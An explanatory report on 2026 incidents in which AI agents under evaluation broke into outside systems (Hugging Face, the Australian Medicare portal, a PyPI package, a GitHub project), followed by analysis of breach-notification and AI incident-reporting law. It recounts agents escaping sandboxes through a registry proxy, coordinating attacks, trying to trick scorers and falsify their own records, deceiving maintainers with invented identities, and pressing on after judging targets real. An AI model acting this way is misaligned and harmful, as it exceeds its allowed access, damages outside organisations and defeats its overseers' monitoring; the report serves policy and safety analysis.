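# How governments have responded to AI agents that break into computer systems: reporting duties, hacking law, security guidance and incident databases

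## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted on outside systems

An AI agent is an AI model that has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. During 2026, agents run by OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests AI models) acted on computer systems and people unrelated to their assigned tasks, and several of the agents broke into systems. No human had told them to attack those targets, and the organisations running them took days or months to notice.

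An agentic incident is an event like this, in which an agent's own unexpected actions affect systems or people outside its task. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, the operator is whoever runs the agent, and the affected organisation is the outsider whose systems the agent enters or alters. The developer and operator are often the same company, but AISI was running models that Anthropic and OpenAI had trained. The best-documented cases became public between July and October 2026.

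### Evaluations and sandboxes

Most of these agents were undergoing an evaluation, a test of what a model can or will do. A cybersecurity evaluation measures how well a model can break into computers. In a common format, the capture-the-flag exercise, the operator hides a piece of secret data (the flag) on another machine, and the agent has to retrieve it.

Developers want to know how dangerous a model is before they release it. A commercial model normally runs behind classifiers, which are filters that detect and block activity such as hacking. If these are on during a test, a low score might only mean that the classifiers blocked the model. OpenAI (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, explained that it leaves them off to estimate a model's maximum ability. AISI, as a trusted testing partner of the developers, can do the same.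 Even without classifiers, the Claude models in Anthropic's tests kept their safety training, which is part of the model itself.

With the filters gone, much depends on the sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program away from the internet and from real systems. Sandboxes are seldom sealed completely, because an agent that writes and runs code needs software packages, which are stored on public registries. To supply these packages, OpenAI ran an internal copy of a product called Artifactory, according to its August technical report. Artifactory fetched packages from outside and passed them on, so the agents never had to connect to the internet. All the agents used the same service, and many shared one set of login credentials for it.

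### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents had no legitimate reason to access it. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through a specified vulnerability. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR, an independent AI evaluation group, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task.

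OpenAI traced the behaviour back to 8 May, when an agent in a training run could not reach some files on Google Drive and tried to force Artifactory to fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Within a week other agents were leaving each other notes in the same place, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. A team inside OpenAI saw some of these warning signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders linked it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic took Artifactory offline, and the responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

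The next day agents found another way out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their test and found login credentials that its users had left publicly exposed. On 11 July they published a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets. They then began running their own commands, and in under 13 hours they went from one compromised process to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered one repository and proposed a change to its code, but the change never went into production.

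METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, each meant to be isolated in its own sandbox, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimated that the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of it. These figures are estimates because the three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they used AI agents that they called unreliable for much of the reading.

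METR also found that the attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents, grew out of an effort to trick the automated scorer. OpenAI had first said that the models broke in to steal test solutions, but the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the correct flag for any task. They then set about learning how the scorer worked so they could trick it, in case it read their transcripts and disqualified them for getting the flag the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

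Hugging Face was the first to notice the compromise, which was flagged by its monitoring system, a tool that uses a language model to sort security signals. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and reported the matter to law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack but did not know whose system it was. When its staff tried to analyse the attacker's commands with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests, so the staff used GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines.

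OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its research infrastructure, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. Responders made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. Its statement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" is fair with regard to its own network, but the alert came eleven days after the agents had reached the internet and three days after Hugging Face had publicly announced the break-in.

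Some accounts give the attack's length as two and a half days and others as four and a half. Both figures are right, but they measure different things. Hugging Face wrote that the agents spent roughly two and a half days "inside our infrastructure", in a passage that skybrian copied to the discussion site Tildes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That fits OpenAI's dating of the compromise itself to 11 to 13 July. In the same passage, the roughly 17,600 attacker actions that Hugging Face recovered run from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, or about four and a half days. Dubach uses this longer figure for the campaign as a whole in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

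Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but found no tampering with the models and datasets its users see. It had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials. According to OpenAI's later report, agents also copied a private archive belonging to another security benchmark and uploaded an encrypted copy to a public page. Agents also used accounts on four other services, and they broke into an application hosted by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for attacks.

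### Anthropic's intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Staff began reading old transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. By 24 July they had found three break-ins among 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the break-ins publicly on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

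In every case the task was a capture-the-flag exercise built by an outside firm, Irregular. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines had a live connection. The prompt also set no limit on where Claude could look for the flag.

One exercise featured a made-up company whose name matched a real web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target, found the real company instead, and attacked it in four runs, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack. In a follow-up assessment published in September, Anthropic (2026) reported that the model had also deleted records.

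Claude Mythos 5 read in the exercise's fictional documents that staff at an invented company were supposed to install a certain software package from PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. No such package existed, so Claude made a malicious one under that name and published it. To open an account it needed an email address, which in turn required a phone number. Claude tried and failed to find money for a phone number, then found an email provider that did not require one. The package was up for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including a scanner at a security company, and Claude used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, Claude had noted in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that everything was staged, partly because the clocks showed 2026.

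An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application using well-known techniques. It later detected that the machine it had compromised was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, inferred that the target was real, and stopped.

None of the victims had complained, so Anthropic would probably not have looked for the intrusions without OpenAI's announcement. The two organisations it could reach by 30 July had not detected anything, although the earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic's search missed a fourth intrusion, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August while putting together transcripts for METR. Anthropic then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

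### The UK AI Security Institute's agent on GitHub

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents practise attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, counted 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of those runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

In the most serious case, one Mythos 5 agent made a sustained attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its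 code. One agent also left public notes offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found the notes and reused the accounts it had left behind.

A human maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases it had been narrowly avoided because people were alert. AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, three days in, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team shut down every run within an hour. That was much faster than either company managed, though AISI acknowledged that live monitoring designed for the test could have caught the agent sooner.

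### Claude on ordinary websites

The incidents that Anthropic reported on 9 October look different, because nobody had asked the agent in the best-known one to hack anything. Anderson (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*, that Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then carry them out. On 18 July it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved killing. In a separate case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before doing so.

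Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after Claude submitted it, and the delay was much of what angered the police (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026). The practical damage seems to have been slight. The tip was marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026), but the police pointed out that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Anthropic's report, "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", covered other unintended actions on real sites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction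 instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In Philadelphia, Claude used a public form as any visitor could, so there was no break-in. The problem was the content it entered. An incident can therefore upset an outside organisation a good deal without resembling hacking.

### How the agents reached the internet

OpenAI had built barriers to keep its agents off the internet, but the agents got through them by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory that its maker did not know about. Anthropic's intrusions happened because a misconfiguration left open an environment that was supposed to be closed, so Claude had no barrier to break. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access because it wanted its tests to reflect what a capable human attacker, who would have the internet, could do. Anthropic's *Improving our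 alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes the same distinction between its own misconfigured environments and AISI's decision to grant access. The Philadelphia agent's access was also deliberate, since its task was to act on live webpages.

How much blame an operator bears depends partly on whether agents escaped its sandbox through an unknown flaw, it left a connection open by mistake, or it opened one on purpose and misjudged what would follow. These categories overlap, however. Agents got past OpenAI's barriers through a new flaw in July, but agents had been getting out through Artifactory since May, and the company had restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of the service. AISI granted internet access deliberately, but some of its prompts were also misconfigured, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the rules.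 AISI does not think this explains everything, because agents misbehaved in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

### The dispute over "rogue AI"

The press was quick to describe the incidents as rebellion. Fortune (2026) referred to OpenAI's "rogue models" in its story on Anthropic's disclosure. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, expressed the worry more carefully. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last. Some evidence supports this worry. METR found that some agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, and that some researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. At AISI, an agent deceived real people although nobody had prompted it to.

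Others place more responsibility on the humans involved. Dubach argues that 17,600 actions "do not make a rogue AI", and that what the models did should be distinguished from what the surrounding system permitted. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) likewise presented the disclosures as raising questions about how laboratories secure their test environments. Anthropic made this argument about its own models in July, writing that they had been told they were in a simulation and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends.

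By September Anthropic thought its July account had made claims that were too strong, because they relied on what Claude wrote in its reasoning. Researchers had since re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic identified two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning, which it described as reading the evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. The research model that had originally stopped on its own also kept going in most re-runs.

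"Rogue" is a poor word for these agents if it suggests that they had plans of their own. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the exercise, OpenAI describes its models as fixated on the test, and AISI's agent was trying to solve the challenge it had been given. Greenblatt adds that the agents at OpenAI, despite all their tampering, only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and usually targeted the scoring software. The operators also played a part. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

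But negligence does not explain why some models do much more damage than others under similar conditions. Anthropic built a replica of a misconfigured exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. The replica was a simulation, and the newer models took such action only after saying so, so the exact rates may not carry over to real systems. All the models were given the same exercise, though, so the gap between them is harder to blame on the operator.

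## Telling the organisation that was broken into

Breach-notification laws require the organisation that was broken into to tell a regulator, and sometimes its customers, within hours or days of finding out. These laws mostly do not cover the operator of the agent that broke in, and none of the main ones requires the operator to warn the organisation. This mattered in 2026 because the operator was sometimes the only party that knew about the break-in. In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal in June, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September.

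### What the affected organisation has to report

The main duties in Europe, the US and Australia differ in whom they cover and how fast they run.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU and UK versions) | Organisations that control personal data, to the data-protection authority | 72 hours | In force since 2018 |
| NIS2 (EU) | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, to a national authority or response team | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report within a month | Works through national laws, which were due by October 2024 |
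| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, to their regulator and the national cyber response team | 24 hours, then a fuller report in 72 hours | Introduced in November 2025, still a bill in July 2026 |
| CIRCIA (US) | Critical-infrastructure companies, to the federal cybersecurity agency CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Passed in 2022; draft rule in 2024; CISA moved its target for the final rule to May 2026 |
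| Notifiable Data Breaches scheme (Australia) | Government agencies and larger businesses, to the privacy regulator and the people at risk | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach | In force since 2018 |
| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (Australia) | Companies responsible for critical infrastructure, to the Australian Signals Directorate | 12 hours for a significant impact, 72 hours for a lesser one | Reporting duty in force since 2022 |

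The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies most widely because it covers almost all organisations that hold personal data. They must report a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. They must also tell the individuals affected if the risk to them is high. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and dropping the duty to report lower-risk breaches. In a July 2026 briefing on the Hugging Face attack, the law firm HSF Kramer still gave the limit as 72 hours.

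These reporting duties do not depend on whether the attacker was human. The GDPR defines a personal data breach by the failure of security and what happened to the data. The definition expressly includes accidents, so an employee can cause a breach by losing an unencrypted laptop. HSF Kramer wrote that the involvement of a human perpetrator "has never been an element". When Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly, it did not know whose agents were responsible, and it would not have needed to know to file a report.

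The cybersecurity laws work in much the same way. Under NIS2, the EU's second directive on network and information security, the victim must send an early warning whether or not it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, though the warning should indicate whether it does. CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, does exempt attacks carried out in good faith at the request of the system's owner, such as those by hired security testers. The exemption would not cover an agent that got out of somebody else's test, since the owner never requested the attack. Nobody has to report under CIRCIA until CISA's final rule takes effect.

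The more serious limit is that the reporting deadlines start to run only when the victim becomes aware of the breach. This is reasonable for victims, who cannot report what they have not noticed, but it means that a victim who never learns of a breach never has to report it, and the people whose data leaked may never hear about it. For the organisations that Claude broke into without their noticing, any deadlines they faced could not have started until Anthropic told them.

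Under guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data-protection authorities, an organisation that hears of a possible breach from somebody else may investigate for a short time before it counts as aware of the breach and the GDPR's reporting deadline starts to run. The GDPR then requires it to report what it knows by the deadline, even if its investigation is unfinished, and lets it send further details in phases. OpenAI, the operator in the Medicare case, had no such deadline, and it waited to finish its investigation.

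### Whether the operator has to warn the victim

Breach law sometimes requires one company to alert another. Under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data on a client's behalf, such as a payroll provider, must tell the client about a breach without undue delay. OpenAI was not handling data for Hugging Face or the Australian government when its agents entered their systems, so this duty did not apply.

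A company covered by NIS2 that lost control of an internal server to its own agents, as OpenAI did with Artifactory, might well have to report it, but the report would go to a public authority and would concern the damage to the company's own network. AI-specific laws in the EU and some US states also require developers to report certain incidents to a government body.

Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis, that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts to anyone. They say companies decide for themselves how, when and what to report. One of their examples is Google, whose Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

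The gap probably exists because breach laws were designed for attackers who hide, such as ransomware gangs, and who are unlikely to obey an order to notify their victims. The operator of an AI agent, by contrast, is usually an identifiable company that did not want the break-in to happen and has a complete record of what the agent did. It may be the victim's best source of information about the break-in.

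The operator also has reasons to keep quiet. A warning is an admission that the recipient may pass to a lawyer or the police. The early facts can be wrong, and a company that reported every odd web request by every agent would send recipients too many trivial reports. These are decent reasons to set a threshold and label early findings as provisional, but weaker reasons to stay silent once the operator knows that its agent ran commands on someone else's server. The victim needs to close the security hole, replace any stolen credentials and save its logs before they expire, and it can start on all three with very little information.

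Developers have so far followed their own practices for telling affected organisations. Anthropic told the organisations within days of finding its first three break-ins. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. HSF Kramer expects the kind of prompt communication and cooperation that followed to become a benchmark for later incidents. Such a benchmark could matter in a negligence claim, but it would not be a rule with a deadline.

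### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia is the government agency responsible for Medicare, the country's national health insurance scheme. It runs a public website of statistics such as spending on medicines. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the break-in, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged them into a timeline in Australian Eastern Standard Time, which shows who was responsible for most of the delay.

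#### 19 June to 12 August

OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per head on skin medicines in communities across the state of Victoria. The company never intended to release the model and was running it without the full safeguards of its public products. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics, according to the company's statement of 28 September, which *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reported.

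It had trouble finding the figure. At around 4 to 5 am on Friday 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency, the agent turned to the Medicare portal. It found that it could make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting page, with no account or password. It used this access to look through technical information and source code, still searching for the number it had started with. (It was still 18 June in California, which probably explains why some accounts give that date.)

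Neither OpenAI nor the organisation that was broken into noticed the Medicare intrusion when it happened. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack prompted the company to review what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.

OpenAI is responsible for most of this delay, because it was running the agent and had a record of everything the agent did. But Services Australia did not detect the unauthorised commands on its server either. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, that the biggest lesson was how long both OpenAI and the government took to detect the incident.

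#### 12 August to 10 September

OpenAI then knew about the break-in for at least 29 days without telling the Australian government. OpenAI alone was responsible for this part of the delay, which is the hardest part to excuse. During that time, OpenAI knew, and Services Australia did not, that a flaw in a government server let an outsider run commands without a password. There was no reason to assume that nobody else would find it.

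OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an address the agency keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The email presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", but in the body OpenAI's security team explained that one of its models had made the server carry out instructions, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. The team offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

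#### 10 to 24 September

After the email arrived, the delay was the government's. Services Australia's staff checked the inbox once a day, but they missed the email on Thursday and found it at 2.12 pm on Friday, almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, the cybersecurity team began an initial check that the flaw was real. The team's head gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up", and the agency's round-the-clock security centre worked on the problem overnight. The team confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday 15 September, five days after the email. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, the national agency for such incidents, received Services Australia's report the same day, according to Coker.

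Those who would have to decide what to do learned of the breach another four days later, nine days after OpenAI's email. They were the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute. By then government staff were worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it in New York on the evening of 23 September (24 September in Australia). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) is the official transcript.

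The announcement came 97 days after the breach. OpenAI sent its email after 83 days, and the government accounts for the other 14. Some of the government's delay was reasonable, because an agency should check a stranger's claim before it alerts the prime minister. OpenAI's choice of inbox and subject must also have added to the delay, since the tip-off channel was meant for reports of software flaws and the staff who opened the email treated it as a possible one. But the email plainly stated that an AI model had run instructions on a government server, so somebody who read it closely on the Friday could have raised the alarm before the weekend.

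### OpenAI's explanation

In *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. According to Fischer and Presta's summary, the company conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology in person at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He told the hearing that the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon said OpenAI would now notify the relevant parties of a breach immediately and send regular updates. It was also reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. He supported mandatory reporting of breaches, in Australia and elsewhere.

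OpenAI's notice was inaccurate despite the delay. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement published 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia. An agency that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to change them quickly. OpenAI could have sent the same incomplete account in August and corrected it later, and Services Australia would have been better off.

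Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites. He added that it would have notified the government of any breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic's record in July is consistent with this if the days are counted from discovery, but it took about three months to find the earliest of the break-ins it disclosed that month. It did not tell the Philadelphia police about Claude's false tip from July until the day after Orr spoke.

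OpenAI's statement also covered three other Australian bodies, and these cases show how hard it would be to define what an operator must report. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of that information was meant to be accessible. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model sent requests through a public mapping tool, which supplies its own credentials to visitors' browsers, and received job logs and configuration details. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the data they downloaded appears to have been public. Any sensible definition would include the Medicare break-in, but whether it included the other three would depend on how it treated failed attempts and data that an owner exposed by mistake.

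### Australia's response

When Albanese disclosed the incident, he called it unacceptable and ordered an urgent review. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said a taskforce would examine whether OpenAI had broken Australian law and whether the law was fit for AI of this kind, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Marles described the impact as relatively minor, which is fair as far as patients are concerned, since nobody has found evidence that the agent saw an individual's medical records. He also claimed that the system had "not been in any way compromised", which is hard to reconcile with an earlier email in which OpenAI described running instructions on the server. Albanese was more careful, saying only that there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the Services Australia network.

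*OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set up an Australian taskforce separate from the government's.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet conducted the government's review with five other bodies, including the Australian Signals Directorate and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Services Australia also took part, so the agency that left the email unread helped to assess how the government had handled it. The government published 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all. It initially withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

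PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticises both OpenAI and the government. The reviewers found OpenAI's engagement constructive once it had made contact, but judged the timing and method of its first disclosure inadequate. They found that the government's incident procedures worked well for malicious attacks but had no means of recognising an incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether it was a new kind of incident, so nobody considered its policy implications early on. The reviewers wanted technical agencies to share information faster with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who had learned of the breach four days after the Australian Cyber Security Centre did.

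In an earlier audit of how agencies manage cyber incidents, the ANAO, Australia's national audit office, made ten recommendations to Services Australia, which agreed to all of them. The ANAO also found that 82 per cent of the government bodies it counted reported having an incident response plan, but a plan is of limited use if the first warning arrives in an inbox that staff check once a day.

The third recommendation, the important one for reporting, is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and agentic cyber incidents. The fourth is that it explore ways to support timely reports. Neither would commit the government to much, but ministers went further when they announced their plans. They want a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government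 of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator could also penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models. The government has also promised changes to the criminal law and intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

How much a reporting duty would have helped in June depends on when the deadline starts to run. If Australia had already required operators to report within 72 hours of becoming aware of a break-in, as the GDPR requires of victims, OpenAI would have had to send its notice by about 15 August, some 26 days earlier than it did. The duty would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, because only better monitoring could have done that. A named contact who answers at any hour would have saved a few more days in September.

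The Australian plan also has a gap that the Medicare case does not show. Companies would have to notify the government, which was the victim in that case. If an agent broke into a private Australian company, the proposal as announced would not require the operator to tell that company, which would have to rely on the regulator to pass on the warning.

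## Developers' duties to report incidents to a regulator

A few AI laws require developers to report incidents, which breach laws mostly do not. Developers report to a government body, not to the affected organisation.

American laws that require developers to report incidents cover only those that kill or injure people or cause enormous damage, plus a small class in which a model deceives its own developer. A California official said that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify. The EU's rules came closer to covering it, and OpenAI told EU regulators about the attack.

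| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | January 2027 |
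| SB 315 (Illinois) | Developers of frontier models | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | AI Office, part of the European Commission | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the Code of Practice | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

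### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total includes the computing used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year counts as "large" and has extra duties. Companies seldom publish how much computing they used to train a model, so outsiders often cannot tell which models exceed the threshold. The law encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below it.

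The developer has the duty to report even if someone else was running the agent. When the UK AI Security Institute's tests went wrong in July, any duty to report to California would have belonged to Anthropic or OpenAI, which had trained the models, and they could have reported only after learning what had happened.

What a developer has to report is a critical safety incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as any one of four events:

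- **Weights:** somebody accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

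Two of these depend on the meaning of catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a very high threshold. The law defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

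Late amendments to SB 53 limited certain incident categories to cases that actually result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. SB 53's whistleblower protections still use a slightly wider definition, under which a theft of model weights counts even if it results only in property damage.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that also handles disasters such as wildfires. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use at the time. The developer may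 amend the report later, and members of the public can also file reports.

The public cannot see these reports because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public-records law. The office will publish only anonymised totals, once a year. It or the state Attorney General may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. That list does not include foreign governments or private victims, so even if the Medicare break-in had been reportable in California, the law did not provide for telling Australia.

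*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), archived in full by AGORA, allows only the Attorney General to sue over a missing report and caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones must report incidents but face no fine under it if they don't. For a large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from the California model, but amendments brought it close. They were signed on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. The act will apply from 1 January 2027, according to the version in the state's legal code, the New York State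 Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

The biggest change is that a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of deciding that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Counting from reasonable belief stops a company from delaying the deadline by putting off its formal conclusion. If the Medicare break-in had counted as an incident, a rule worded like New York's would have made it difficult for OpenAI to finish its investigation before telling anyone.

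Penalties in New York rise to $3 million for repeat violations and again apply only to large developers. Reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. Large developers must also file the names of three people the state can contact and pay a share of the cost of running the office that receives the reports.

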